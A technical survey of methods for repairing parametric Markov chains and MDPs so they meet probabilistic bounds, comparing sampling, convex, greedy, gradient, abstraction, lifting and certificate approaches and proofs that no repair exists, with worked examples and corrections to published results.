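Any large penalty would do in place of 10,000. Chen and colleagues look for low scores in three ways.

Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk through the parameter space. From the current point v it proposes a new point v′, for example by drawing a random line through v and choosing a random permitted point on it. It always moves to v′ if the score O is lower there. Otherwise it moves with probability e^(−(O(v′) − O(v))), so it almost never moves from a repair to a point that violates the property.

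The cross-entropy method divides the parameter space into cells and samples them all equally at first. After each round, it increases the probability of sampling from the cells that produced low scores. The new probabilities are a weighted average of the old ones and those estimated from the latest samples, so they change gradually.

Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of points through the parameter space. At each step, a point's velocity depends on its previous velocity, the direction of the best position it has visited, the direction of the best position any point has visited, and some randomness. The search ends when all the points have almost stopped moving.

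All three methods return a point that the model checker has tested, so the repair is valid for every policy. Its cost is an upper bound on the minimum cost, but sampling gives no lower bound, because a lower-cost repair could lie between the tested points. For the same reason, a failed search doesn't prove that no repair exists.

### A virus in a network

Chen and colleagues tried both methods on a model of a computer virus in a three-by-three grid of nodes. The virus starts in one corner and spreads from infected nodes to their neighbours. "Barrier" nodes scan the traffic between the "low" nodes, where the virus starts, and the "high" nodes, which include its target in the opposite corner. At each attack, the attacked node's firewall detects the virus with probability 0.5. If it doesn't, the virus infects the node with probability 0.5. The model has 809 states, and a policy determines which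 node the virus attacks next.

The expected number of attacks before the virus infects the target must be at least 20 for every policy. In the original model the minimum is 16, because the shortest route infects four nodes and each takes four attacks on average. The repair can raise the detection probability by x at the low and high nodes and by y at the barrier nodes, with a penalty of x² + y².

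The published results fit a grid whose middle row consists of barrier nodes. In this reconstruction, the two routes that matter have the following expected numbers of attacks:

- Through one barrier node and three others: 6/(0.5 − x) + 2/(0.5 − y)
- Through three barrier nodes and one other: 2/(0.5 − x) + 6/(0.5 − y)

If the repair considers only the route through one barrier node, the optimal way to raise that route's expected number of attacks to 20 is about x = 0.12, y = 0.025, with an objective value of 0.015. But the route through three barrier nodes then takes only about 17.9 attacks, so the model still violates the requirement. The optimal repair for both routes is x = y = 0.1, with an objective value of exactly 0.02. Both routes then take exactly 20 attacks, so this repair lies on the boundary where the virus's best policy changes from one route to the other.

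This table gives the results for the region method and for five runs of each sampling method. Each sampling run searched for the lowest cost within a limited number of samples.

| Method | Time | Cost of the repair found |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | 2 minutes | 0.02044 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 10.3 to 18.6 seconds | 0.02164 to 0.02701 |
| Cross-entropy | 6.5 to 12.1 seconds | 0.02106 to 0.02368 |
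| Particle swarm | 4.4 to 6.3 seconds | 0.02000 to 0.02040 |

The region method stopped with up to 5% of the parameter space undecided. Its repair, x ≈ 0.09902 and y ≈ 0.10313, has a cost about 2% above the minimum in the reconstruction. Particle swarm optimisation found a better repair in all five runs and was about twenty times as fast. Without the reconstruction, however, its result would not rule out a repair with a cost of 0.015.

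The region method should have an advantage here, but Chen and colleagues report no lower bound for this model. Their extension of PRISM computed only upper bounds on a minimum. A lower bound from the undecided regions would have been useless here anyway. Three lines of undecided regions remained because the algorithm can't decide a region in which the virus's best policy changes. In the reconstruction, one of these lines is the diagonal x = y, which starts at the unrepaired model. The undecided region at that starting point has a corner with cost zero, so the lower bound would stay zero however often the algorithm split the region.

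The algorithm could avoid this problem by looking for one policy that violates the requirement everywhere in a region. Such a policy shows that the region contains no repair, even if it isn't the best policy for the virus. Near the unrepaired model, either route would be enough to show this. The algorithm has to cover every policy only when proving that the property holds.

The weak results of Markov chain Monte Carlo may come from its acceptance rule. With x and y between 0 and 0.3, the costs of any two repairs differ by at most 0.16, so the published formula accepts a move to a higher-cost repair with probability at least e^(−0.16), or about 0.85. The walk therefore favors lower-cost repairs only slightly. Multiplying the cost by a large constant would strengthen this bias.

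In a further set of runs, the search could stop as soon as it found a repair with a cost of at most 0.0225. Cross-entropy and particle swarm optimisation each succeeded in four of five runs, and Markov chain Monte Carlo succeeded in two. Chen and colleagues describe the first two methods as stable, but each failed once in five runs, so it may be worth repeating the search.

Cubuktepe and colleagues compared sampling with their own method, which uses convex approximations, on a larger model of a file-transfer protocol with 17,415 states. The probability of reaching the target had to be at most 0.9. An implementation of the sampling approach found a repair with a cost of 0.064 in 2.4 seconds. Their own method took 21.93 seconds and found one with a cost of 0.013.

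The two repairs lowered the probability to 0.58 and 0.79, well below the limit of 0.9. If the objective is to minimize the sum of squared changes, both repairs can be improved by scaling all their changes down by the same factor until the probability reaches 0.9. Bisection finds a suitable factor with a few runs of an ordinary model checker.

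## Solving repair problems with many states or parameters

Computing the rational function f takes longer as a model gains states, and much longer as it gains parameters. Junges and colleagues took about 50 minutes to compute f for a model of a fault-tolerant circuit that has about 1.7 million states and two parameters. The resulting f had 10,260 terms. Cubuktepe and colleagues report that the tool PROPhESY failed to compute f within 100 seconds for a model of several dice that has only 156 states but four parameters.

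Methods for larger problems avoid computing f. Most alternate between improving the parameter values and running an ordinary model checker, which can handle millions of states once every probability is a number.

### Convex approximation

The encoding with one value variable per state doesn't need f, but it isn't convex. Cubuktepe and colleagues replace it with a series of geometric programs. In a geometric program, all unknowns are positive and a typical constraint requires a sum of terms to be at most 1, where each term is a positive number times powers of the unknowns. Replacing each unknown with the exponential of a new one makes the problem convex, so a solver can find the global optimum efficiently.

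For the car that always overtakes, let c, w and g be the probabilities of colliding, staying behind and getting clear in one attempt, and let y be the value of the state "behind". Dividing the inequality y ≥ c + wy by y gives c/y + w ≤ 1, which has the form a geometric program requires. The equation c + w + g = 1 does not, because a geometric program allows equations only between single terms. Cubuktepe and colleagues relax it to c + w + g ≤ 1 and minimise 1/c + 1/w + 1/g, which pushes the three probabilities back up. With a limit of 0.03 on the collision probability, the solution is c ≈ 0.026, w ≈ 0.146 and g ≈ 0.829. These add up to 1 and meet the limit exactly, so they are a repair, but one that still changes the model more than necessary.

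Any solution whose rows add up to 1 satisfies the property, because the value variables can't be lower than the true probabilities. But a row can add up to less than 1 even when the original problem has a solution, contrary to what Cubuktepe and colleagues claim. Suppose a run always fails after choice A and fails half the time after choice B, and the limit on failure is 0.55. Choosing A with probability 0.1 meets the limit. But the geometric program gives A a probability of 0.32 and B a probability of 0.46, because these values make the sum of reciprocals smaller. Scaling them up until they add up to 1 gives a failure probability of 0.71. It is easy to detect that a row adds up to less than 1, but the first stage can still miss a repair that exists.

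The second stage starts from a valid repair and minimises the actual cost. It replaces each sum in an equation with a single term that has the same value and slopes at the current point. For example, if the current point is a fair coin, with probability p of heads and p̄ of tails, p + p̄ = 1 becomes 2√(p·p̄) = 1. The approximation is good only near that point, so each unknown may change by at most a factor t, a range called the trust region. If the solver lowers p to 0.4, the approximate equation gives p̄ = 0.625. These add up to 1.025, so the algorithm rescales them to about 0.39 and 0.61 and runs the model checker PRISM to find the exact probability of the property. Rescaling can push that probability over the limit, so it's safest to accept a step only if PRISM's result is within the limit.

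The algorithm stops when a round improves the objective by less than 0.001, which happened in fewer than 12 rounds on every benchmark. The result is at best a local optimum.

If an upper bound must hold for every policy, the separate inequalities for each action also fit into a geometric program.

Cubuktepe and colleagues measured how long it took to find parameter values that satisfy a bound on a probability and a bound on an expected cost. In some runs they also maximised the probability of reaching good states. In the runs with only the bounds, they compared their method with Z3, a general solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. Each model in this table has two parameters, and the time limit was 90 minutes.

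| Model | States | Bounds only | Bounds and objective | Z3, bounds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer (chain) | 5,382 | 3.6 s | 23 s | 904 s |
| File transfer (chain) | 112,646 | 479 s | 3,542 s | Timed out |
| File transfer (MDP) | 112,846 | 712 s | 4,319 s | Timed out |
| Fault-tolerant circuit (chain) | 35,122 | 106 s | 1,182 s | 11 s |
| Consensus protocol (MDP) | 65,552 | 1,362 s | Timed out | Timed out |

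Extra parameters add little to the running time. Going from two to four parameters on the larger file-transfer chain raised it by 18% when the problem included an objective. On the model with several dice, the convex method took less than a second with up to eight parameters, while Z3 usually took about 15 seconds. But Z3 was faster on the circuit.

### Repair by multiplying probabilities

Adding a repair parameter to one probability and subtracting it from another introduces a minus sign, which a geometric program doesn't allow. Cubuktepe and colleagues propose multiplying instead, so a transition's probability changes from a to m·a, where m is an unknown positive multiplier. The graph stays fixed because a positive multiplier can't turn a positive probability into zero.

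They suggest minimising the sum of the squared multipliers "with some regularization", which they don't specify. Without the right regularisation, this sum doesn't measure how much the model changes, because it is smallest when all multipliers are 0, whereas the unchanged model has all multipliers equal to 1. For example, the overtaking row of the truck model has probabilities 0.2, 0.76 and 0.04, and its unchanged multipliers give a sum of 3. The smallest sum that keeps the row's probabilities adding up to 1 is about 1.6, and it changes them to 0.065, 0.933 and 0.003, so the optimiser would alter this row even if the model needed no repair.

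The cost function m + 1/m has the required form, is lowest at m = 1, and treats doubling and halving a probability as equally large changes. The more obvious correction, (m − 1)², doesn't have the required form because its −2m term has the wrong sign. Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, m + 1/m discourages large relative changes to the probabilities of rare events, which safety repairs often have to change.

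Cubuktepe and colleagues also compared their method with the solver Ipopt on a die with two biased coins, where the probability of rolling a 2 had to fall from 1/6 to at most 0.125. Their repair reached 0.1248 at a cost of 0.0128, and Ipopt's reached 0.125 at a cost of 0.1025. They conclude that their result is "nearly optimal", but its cost is about an eighth of that of the solution it is supposed to approximate. Either the two costs measure different things, Ipopt stopped at a poor local optimum, or one of the numbers is a misprint.

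### Greedy local repair

A cheaper idea is to change one row at a time. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, start from valid parameter values and repeat these steps:

1. Run a model checker to find the probability x_s of reaching the bad state from every state s.
2. Stop if the value of the initial state is within the bound.
3. Choose a state and shift some of its outgoing probability from successors with high values to successors with low values, as far as the parameters permit.

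In one example, a robot and an object move between two places, and catching the object at place 2 is dangerous. The chance of a dangerous catch is 1/2 from each of the two states in which the robot hasn't yet caught the object. Changing the robot's behaviour in only one of these states lowers the chance from that state to 1/3. It also lowers the chance from the other state to 4/9, because a run that starts there can pass through the changed state.

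A local repair never makes any state worse, because the old values satisfy x_s ≥ Σ P′(s, t) · x_t in every state after the change. They are therefore upper bounds on the new probabilities, as the value variables are for MDPs.

The order of repairs matters. Pathak and colleagues follow the most probable path to the bad state and prefer to change states near its end. Changing one of these states later would alter the values that earlier repairs relied on and could undo those repairs.

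They also prove a completeness theorem, which states that the algorithm stops after finitely many steps if every repair moves at least a fixed amount of probability, or as much as the parameters allow. According to the theorem, it then either satisfies the bound or has minimized the probability of the bad state. This is correct if no parameter appears in more than one row, because each row can then be improved independently, much as a policy can be improved one state at a time.

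The theorem is stated for all parametric chains, but the die with one coin is a counterexample. Lowering the probability of heads reduces the chance of rolling a 1 from the start state and from H, but raises it from HH, where tails gives a 1. A local repair must improve every row it changes, and changing the coin changes all three, so the algorithm finds no repair and returns the fair coin. Yet a coin that lands heads with probability 0.42 satisfies the requirement.

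Greedy repair does not guarantee minimal cost either. Pathak and colleagues keep the changes in the chosen row small, but they choose the row without regard to cost. In the network with routes A and B, the most probable way to lose a message is over B, although A carries twice the traffic. A greedy repair that changes only B has to lower B's loss rate by 0.09 to bring the overall loss to 9%. Lowering A's loss rate by 0.045 would have the same effect. If the cost is the sum of absolute changes, the greedy repair has twice the cost of the repair to A.

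The method's strength is its speed. In one set of tests, a robot crosses a grid, and the repair must lower its chance of entering a fatal square to 0.001.

| States | Model checking | Total time | Original probability | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,537 | After each repair | 193 s | 0.130 | Below 0.001 |
| 262,145 | After each repair | Timed out after 2,700 s | 0.168 | 0.101 |
| 262,145 | After every 20 repairs | 167 s | 0.168 | 0 (rounded) |
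| 1,048,577 | After every 100 repairs | 407 s | 0.105 | 0.036 |

Model checking and choosing the next state take nearly all the time, so checking less often saves a lot of time, but it also makes the repair overshoot. Repairing the model with 262,145 states reduced the probability far below the required 0.001 and changed 1,760 transitions. On the largest grid, the program finished, but its result was still 36 times the limit.

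The largest model in the tests, a version of the anonymity protocol Crowds with 6.5 million states, took 689 seconds to repair. Pathak and colleagues had deliberately lowered one parameter of the protocol from 0.8 to 0.1, and they used the original model's probability as the bound. In most runs the repair brought the parameter back to about 0.8, which they count as a success. All six repaired models of the fault-tolerant circuit met their bounds, but all six repaired Crowds models remained slightly above theirs. In the largest, the probability was 0.332 and the bound was 0.323. The final model therefore needs an ordinary check against the exact bound.

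### Gradient descent

Pathak and colleagues suggest exploring the connection between their method and gradient descent. Both use the same information about each row, but gradient descent adds up the effects of a parameter on all the rows where it appears. The slope of f in a parameter v is

∂f/∂v = Σ_s n_s · Σ_t (∂P′(s, t)/∂v) · x_t,

where n_s is the expected number of visits to state s before the run ends. The inner sum is the effect of changing one row, and n_s says how often a run uses that row.

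For the die with one fair coin, the expected numbers of visits to the start, H and HH are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Their contributions to the slope are 1/3, 4/9 and −2/9. The negative contribution from HH stops the greedy method, but the total slope is 5/9, so lowering the probability of heads, p, lowers the chance of a 1. That chance has to fall by 1/24, and dividing this by the slope gives an estimated reduction in p of 0.075, to 0.425. The chance of a 1 is then 0.1268. A second such step gives p ≈ 0.4215 and a chance very close to 0.125.

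Computing the slopes for all parameters requires solving only two systems of linear equations, one for the values x_s and one for the expected visits n_s. The number of systems stays the same even if the model has a thousand parameters.

To find a cheap repair, one can minimise the cost plus a penalty for the violation, such as

g(v) + μ · max(0, f(v) − b)²,

where b is the bound and μ is a large number. After each step, the algorithm moves any parameter that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. With a finite μ, the solution usually stays slightly on the wrong side of the bound, so it helps to aim for a slightly stricter one.

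Gradient descent finds a local optimum at best, so one should try several starting points.

In an MDP, the algorithm can use the slope for the current worst policy, but this slope jumps when the worst policy changes. For the radio node with two channels, the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from −1 to +1 at x = 0.05. If the search starts at x = 0 and takes steps of 0.02, it ends up alternating between 0.04 and 0.06. The loss is 0.26 at both points, so the search would never find the repair for a bound of 0.255 unless the steps shrink over time. The geometric program doesn't have this problem, because it includes the inequalities for both channels.

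### Repairing an abstraction of the chain

The methods so far keep every state. Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros instead merge states with the same relevant labels into groups and repair the resulting, much smaller abstract model. For each pair of groups, this model records the lowest and highest probability with which a state in the first group moves into the second. Checking a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal uses only the lowest probabilities. If the abstract model satisfies the bound with these probabilities, so does the original chain.

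Their example is a robot that moves among 16 states and has to reach a green one with probability at least 0.325. The first abstraction has two groups, green and not green, and yields no repair. The algorithm then splits the second group, which gives three groups. It adds the same unknown amount v to each lowest probability on the way to the goal. If x₀ and x₁ are the values of the two groups that aren't green, the equations are

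x₀ = v · x₁ and x₁ = (2/3)x₁ + v.

So x₀ = 3v², and the requirement gives v ≈ 0.329. This is easy to solve, whereas direct repair needs an equation for each of the 16 states. The algorithm then increases the corresponding probabilities in the original chain, takes the same amount away from the other transitions, and checks the abstract model again. If the check fails or there is no solution, it splits groups further. In the worst case it reaches the original chain, so abstraction can't make it miss a repair that direct repair would find.

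The repair with three groups changes the model more than direct repair does. Direct repair alters only three rows, changing three probabilities of 1/3 in each to 0.28, 0.36 and 0.36. The repair with three groups alters most of the chain. It gives many states a new transition with probability 0.329, and three states that the robot could never leave now have an exit. The fixed-graph condition would rule out these new transitions. In a real system, someone would have to check whether they are physically possible.

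Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros compared the algorithm with and without abstraction under a 14-hour time limit. The table gives the sum of the absolute changes in all transition probabilities.

| Model | States | Direct: time | Direct: change | Abstraction: time | Abstraction: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice game | 3,843 | 8.5 hours | 230.6 | 0.1 s | 322.9 |
| Message authentication | 4,804 | 12.3 hours | 268.8 | 0.2 s | 268.8 |
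| Gambler's ruin | 3,521 | 8.0 hours | 30.7 | 45 minutes | 103.4 |
| Zeroconf | 3,203 | 2.6 hours | 57.6 | 0.2 s | 2,624.8 |

Abstraction has no drawback in the authentication protocol, probably because its users all behave alike and one group can represent them. This model, with 9,604 states, was also the largest that the method repaired, and the repair took 0.2 seconds. The gambler's wealth moves up or down by one coin at a time, so there are few useful ways to group the states, and the algorithm had to keep about half as many groups as there were states.

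There may be another explanation for the Zeroconf result, which looks like the worst case for abstraction. In this protocol, a device asks the network n times whether an address is taken, and an error occurs only if every question goes unanswered. The published figures for n = 10 fit a success probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 · 0.99ⁿ), which is 0.32, below the required 0.99. If the larger models use the same probabilities, as the size of the reported changes suggests, then the model with 3,200 questions already satisfies the requirement and neither repair would have been necessary.

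The user can keep splitting groups after the first repair. For a dice game with 7,683 states, the first repair took 0.1 seconds and had a total change of 645. Continuing until there were 3,843 groups took two hours and reduced the change to 489. Even the direct version may not find the smallest change, because it adds the same amount v to every transition it selects.

### Parameter lifting

None of these methods rules out a repair with a lower objective value. Doing so requires a result that holds for every point in a region of parameter values, which parameter lifting provides without computing f.

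Junges and colleagues illustrate it with a chain that goes from the start to state A with probability p and otherwise to state B. State A leads to the target with probability 1 − q and to B with probability q. State B leads to A with probability q and to failure with probability 1 − q. In the region, p ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 and q from 0.4 to 0.7.

To make the target as likely as possible, q should be low in A and high in B. It can't be both at once, and this conflict makes the exact maximum hard to find in large models. Lifting removes the conflict by giving each state its own copy of q. The probability of reaching the target then only rises or only falls as each copy increases, so its maximum lies at an end of the copy's interval. The algorithm turns the two ends into two actions in that state. The result is an ordinary MDP without parameters, and a standard model checker finds its maximum.

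In the example, the best choices are p = 0.8, q = 0.4 in A and q = 0.7 in B, which give an upper bound of 47/60, or about 0.783. The true maximum, with the same q in both states, is 0.629. The bound is loose, but it is enough to prove that every point in the region satisfies a limit of 0.8.

If the limit were 0.75, the algorithm would have to split the region. Dividing the interval for q at 0.55 gives upper bounds of 0.700 and 0.688, so both halves satisfy the limit. As the regions shrink, the copies of q can differ less, so the error approaches zero.

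The method requires a box of parameter values that includes its boundary and on which no transition probability becomes zero. Each probability must be a polynomial in which no parameter has a power above one, or such a polynomial divided by a denominator shared by the whole row of the transition matrix. A state with k different parameters receives 2ᵏ actions.

Eliminating some states before lifting can tighten the bounds. In the example, the probability of eventually reaching the target is 1/(1 + q) from A and q/(1 + q) from B. If direct transitions with these probabilities replace the original ones, each row uses q only once, and the upper bound falls from 0.783 to 0.654. Eliminating only some states is a compromise between computing f completely and treating every occurrence of a parameter as independent. In other models, the merged rows can contain expressions such as q(1 − q), which is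 largest in the middle of the interval. Checking only the endpoints is then not enough, so a more general form of lifting has to find the range of each expression over the whole interval.

Lifting also works for MDPs. To prove that every policy satisfies an upper bound throughout a region, the algorithm lets one opponent choose both the actions and the ends of the intervals, so the result is again an ordinary MDP. To prove that a region contains no repair, it sets up a game in which one player chooses a policy to violate the bound and the other chooses parameter values to prevent this. If the first player wins, a single policy violates the bound everywhere in the region. The 2013 region method lacked this step in the virus model.

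For repair, the algorithm can start with a candidate found by a faster method. It discards every box in which all points cost at least as much as the candidate, and every box that lifting proves to contain no repair. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats. If it discards every point whose cost is lower than the candidate's by more than a chosen tolerance, the candidate is optimal within that tolerance. The number of boxes limits this method, since halving the range of each of 20 parameters just once produces more than a million.

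### Supermartingale certificates

A bug in a model checker can make its answer about a region wrong. A certificate is evidence for the answer that another, simpler program can check. For an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a bad state, the certificate can be a function y on the states that satisfies the inequalities from the encoding of MDPs. Such a function is a supermartingale, meaning that under every action its expected value after one step is at most its current value. Its value in the initial state is the upper bound.

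A single function y can cover a whole region of parameters. In the truck model, let v again be the reduction in the collision probability of an overtaking attempt. If y has the value 0.03 at "behind", the inequalities for both actions hold whenever v is at least 0.016, so every such permitted v is a repair for every policy. If no constant y works, y can depend on the parameters, but the inequalities are then harder to verify.

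Certificates can also describe very large models with a short formula. Suppose that at each step a queue grows by one with probability q and otherwise shrinks by one, and that the run ends when the queue is empty. For a queue of current length n, let

y(n) = (3/7)^(N − n).

This function satisfies the inequality for every q up to 0.3. The probability that a queue of length 1 ever reaches length 10 is therefore at most (3/7)⁹, or about 0.0005. The same formula works if N is a million, and checking it doesn't require listing the states. Finding the formula is the hard part. Programs usually fix its general shape and search for the coefficients. If the search fails, no function of that shape works, but one of a different shape might.

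### Random samples and DIRECT search

Statistical guarantees are weaker but require only an ordinary model checker, which tests N random points in a region. If more than a fraction ε of the region violated the property, the probability that all N points satisfy it would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. If 688 random points all satisfy the property, one can therefore be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of the region violates it. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states or parameters.

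A related technique approximates f by a simple function. It tests random points, then finds the polynomial with the smallest maximum error at those points. This is a linear program in the coefficients. If the polynomial and its error margin have d unknowns in total, then

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + d)

samples are enough to ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the error exceeds the margin on at most a fraction ε of the region. For a quadratic polynomial, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this means 2,782 samples with two parameters and 14,782 with ten. Such an approximation is called probably approximately correct, or PAC.

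A PAC guarantee covers most of a parameter region, but the optimal repair is a single point, usually on the boundary, where even a small error can mean that the repaired model violates the property. One can tighten the property's bound by the error margin, optimise with the polynomial, and check the resulting point with a model checker.

*PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* pairs PAC approximation with DIRECT ("dividing rectangles"), a global search method that evaluates the centre of a box and then splits the box into thirds. In each round, it splits boxes that have a good value at the centre for their size, so it examines promising areas closely but also returns to large unexplored ones. If the objective is continuous, the search eventually comes arbitrarily close to the global optimum. When it stops after a finite time, however, we can tell how close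 it is only if we know a limit on how fast the objective changes. A fixed penalty for violating the property, as in the sampling methods of 2013, makes the objective jump, so a penalty that grows with the size of the violation suits DIRECT better. The number of boxes again makes the search slow when there are many parameters.

### Choosing a method

It often makes sense to use a fast method to find a repair, an ordinary model checker to confirm it, and lifting to find out how much lower the cost of another repair could be. PROPhESY includes lifting, particle swarm optimisation and convex optimisation, so a modeller can try all three on the same model. The table gives the largest reported models where figures are available.

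| Method | States | Parameters | Minimal cost | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing f, then a non-linear solver | 1.7 million for f, with two parameters | Very few | Local optimum, or global with an interval solver | Exact formula for a chain |
| Convex approximation | 112,846 | Up to eight tested, with little slowdown | Local optimum | For the returned model, after a check |
| Greedy repair | 6.5 million | Many, if each appears in only one row | No guarantee | For the returned model, after a check |
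| Gradient descent | As many as a linear solver can handle | Many | Local optimum | For the returned model, after a check |
| Abstraction | 9,604, best if many states are alike | One amount shared by all changes | No guarantee, often far from minimal | For the returned model |
| Parameter lifting | As many as an MDP model checker can handle | Few | Global, within a chosen tolerance | For whole regions |
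| Supermartingale certificate | Unlimited if a short formula exists | Few | Not addressed | For whole regions and every policy, easy to recheck |
| Random samples | As many as a model checker can handle | Many | No guarantee | Statistical, for most of a region |
| DIRECT search | As many as a model checker can handle | Few | Global only in the limit | For the returned model |

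## Establishing that no repair exists

A repair problem is infeasible if no permitted parameter values satisfy the property. Equivalently, as Jansen and colleagues point out, the opposite bound holds at every permitted point. Proving infeasibility therefore requires covering infinitely many points, whereas finding one point that satisfies the property is enough to prove that a repair exists.

### Why a model can be beyond repair

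The two-route network shows the simplest reasons why a repair may not exist. Route A carries two thirds of the messages and loses 6% of those. A repair must reduce the overall loss from 12% to 9%.

Sometimes the repair can change too few states. If it can change only route B, the messages lost on A still make up 4% of all messages, so no repair achieves a limit below 4%. The same reasoning applies to any Markov chain with an upper bound on f. The probability of reaching a bad state without passing through a controllable state doesn't depend on the parameters, so no repair can bring f below it. An ordinary model checker can compute this probability in one run.

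Limits on the size of each change can also rule out a repair. If neither loss rate may fall by more than 0.02, the overall loss can fall only to 10%.

The fixed graph makes repair infeasible when it alone forces the probability to be 0 or 1. For example, if the training data contain no transition into the part of the model where the goal lies, the learned model can't satisfy any positive lower bound on reaching it. A single graph search detects this, so it makes sense to run the search before any optimisation.

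The absence of a repair is harder to diagnose when transitions share parameters. Suppose a run succeeds only if a coin lands heads and then tails. If both tosses use the same coin, which lands heads with probability p, the run succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is never above 1/4, because raising the chance of heads lowers the chance of tails. If each toss had its own coin, the probability of success could come arbitrarily close to 1.

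Finally, two properties can conflict even if each is satisfiable alone. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and two tosses must have at least a 0.4 probability of both landing heads, and the same for tails. The first requirement means p² ≥ 0.4, so p must be at least 0.632. The second means (1 − p)² ≥ 0.4, so p must be at most 0.368.

### What a failed search shows

Bartocci and colleagues show that repair is not always feasible with a Markov chain that has one parameter v, between −0.5 and 0.5. The probability of reaching the target is

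f(v) = (8v² + 2) / (4v² + 3).

One chain with this function simulates two tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + v. The run reaches the target if the tosses agree, starts again after heads then tails, and fails after tails then heads.

Suppose first that the target must have probability at least 0.8. The search usually starts from the unrepaired model, at v = 0, where the probability is 2/3. The slope of f is zero there, so a solver that relies only on slopes finds no direction that reduces the violation, and it can stop and report that the problem is infeasible. But f reaches 0.8 at v ≈ ±0.289, so there are two repairs, and a search that starts at v = 0.1 can find one of them.

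A solver can also stop at a point where every small change makes the violation worse, although a distant point satisfies the property. Its failure then rules out repairs only near that point, and no finite number of failed searches proves infeasibility. Ghosh and colleagues report that the third lane-change property and a limit of 19 attempts in a sensor network are both infeasible, and readers should check whether a proof supports each claim.

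### Using the range of f

For an upper bound on the same chain, there is a short proof. Dividing out the fraction gives

f(v) = 2 − 4 / (4v² + 3).

The last term is largest when v² is smallest, so f has its minimum at v = 0, where it is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. As v approaches 0.5 or −0.5, f approaches 1 without reaching it. Its range over the permitted values therefore includes 2/3 but not 1, and this settles every possible bound b:

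| Requirement on the target | Permitted values satisfy it exactly when |
|---|---|
| Probability at most b | b ≥ 2/3 |
| Probability below b | b > 2/3 |
| Probability at least b | b < 1 |
| Probability above b | b < 1 |

The unrepaired model already has the lowest possible probability, so this chain either satisfies an upper bound without repair or cannot be repaired to satisfy it. The bound of 0.3 that Bartocci and colleagues use in their figure is far below this minimum.

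With several parameters, one has to find the global minimum of f over the permitted box. A local minimum above the bound doesn't rule out a repair, because f may still meet the bound elsewhere in the box.

### Checking the dual argument

Bartocci and colleagues reach the same conclusion with Lagrange duality. They write each constraint as an expression that must be zero or negative, multiply it by a nonnegative number, and add up the results. If a repair existed, every term would be zero or negative at that repair, and so would the sum. Therefore, if some choice of multipliers makes the smallest value of the sum positive, no repair exists, a principle known as weak duality.

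For the example, their sum is

λ₀(f(v) − b) + λ₁(v − 1) + λ₂(−v),

with λ₀ ≥ 0 and the other two multipliers positive. They observe that f is smallest at v = 0 and conclude that the smallest value of the sum is

λ₀(2/3 − b) − λ₁.

If b is below 2/3, a small λ₁ makes this positive, so the repair problem is infeasible.

The conclusion is correct, but two steps need correcting. The last two terms should keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. The probability of heads is 1/2 + v, not v. As written, the constraints require v to be positive, which excludes the point where f is smallest.

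The other mistake is more serious because the method itself is wrong. A sum is not generally smallest where one of its terms is smallest. At v = 0, the slope of the sum is λ₁ − λ₂, so the stated formula is correct only if λ₁ = λ₂. For example, with b = 0.3, λ₀ = 1, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 2, the formula gives 0.267, but the sum falls towards −0.35 as v approaches 0.5, so these multipliers do not prove that no repair exists.

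Choosing λ₁ = λ₂ = μ repairs both steps. The last two terms then add up to −μ, whether one writes them with v or with 1/2 + v. The smallest value of the sum is λ₀(2/3 − b) − μ, which is positive for any b below 2/3 if μ is small enough. (The other outcome of the toss, with probability 1/2 − v, adds another −μ and changes nothing.)

The corrected argument and the direct argument both need the global minimum of f, so duality saves no work for a single property and a simple range of parameters. Duality is more useful when there are several constraints and the sum is convex, because a local solver can then find the sum's global minimum.

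The test also works in only one direction. The proposition by Bartocci and colleagues adds a "converse", that a feasible repair problem has an infeasible dual, but this is only the same statement turned round. An infeasible repair problem can have no suitable multipliers at all. The coin with the two conflicting requirements is an example. The sum for those requirements is

λ₁(0.4 − p²) + λ₂(0.4 − (1 − p)²).

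The weighted sum of the constraints is about −0.6λ₁ + 0.4λ₂ near p = 1 and about 0.4λ₁ − 0.6λ₂ near p = 0. These two values add up to −0.2(λ₁ + λ₂), so at least one of them is negative unless both multipliers are zero. Adding the limits on p only lowers the weighted sum further. Therefore no choice of multipliers can prove that this problem is infeasible, although a two-line algebraic argument does.

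### Interval and SMT solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. For the chain above and a bound of 0.3, it checks whether any v satisfies 8v² + 2 ≤ 0.3(4v² + 3). This simplifies to 6.8v² + 1.1 ≤ 0, which is impossible because a square is never negative. If an exact solver returns "unsatisfiable", this proves that no v in the whole range meets the bound. If it runs out of time, such a v may or may not exist.

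There are two ways to pose the question to a solver. The first includes the equations for all the states, with an unknown for every state and every parameter. The second computes f beforehand and leaves only the parameters as unknowns. Junges and colleagues prefer fewer unknowns because the time to solve such constraints grows exponentially with their number. With three parameters and a thousand states, the first form has 1,003 unknowns and the second has three, but f may be too large to compute.

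An interval solver instead bounds f over a box of parameter values. Jansen and colleagues give an example with a Knuth–Yao die whose tosses alternate between two coins, with probabilities of heads x and y. The probability of rolling a 2 is

f(x, y) = x(1 − x)(1 − y) / (1 − xy).

The probability must be at least 3/20. Fair coins satisfy this requirement, giving 1/6. If the coin biases x and y are restricted to 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 and 3/4 ≤ y ≤ 5/6, Jansen and colleagues state that no point in this box gives a probability above 3/20. Calculus gives a sharper bound, with a maximum of 1/9 at x = 2/3 and y = 3/4.

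An interval solver can prove infeasibility without calculus. It first takes the most favourable value of each factor separately, which gives a numerator of at most 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.25 and a denominator of at least 0.25, so f is at most 0.81. This bound is too loose to prove infeasibility because it treats x as large in one factor and small in another. If the solver divides the range of x into 20 equal pieces and repeats the calculation, f is at most 0.145 on every piece. This violates the requirement, and because the pieces cover the whole box, no repair exists.

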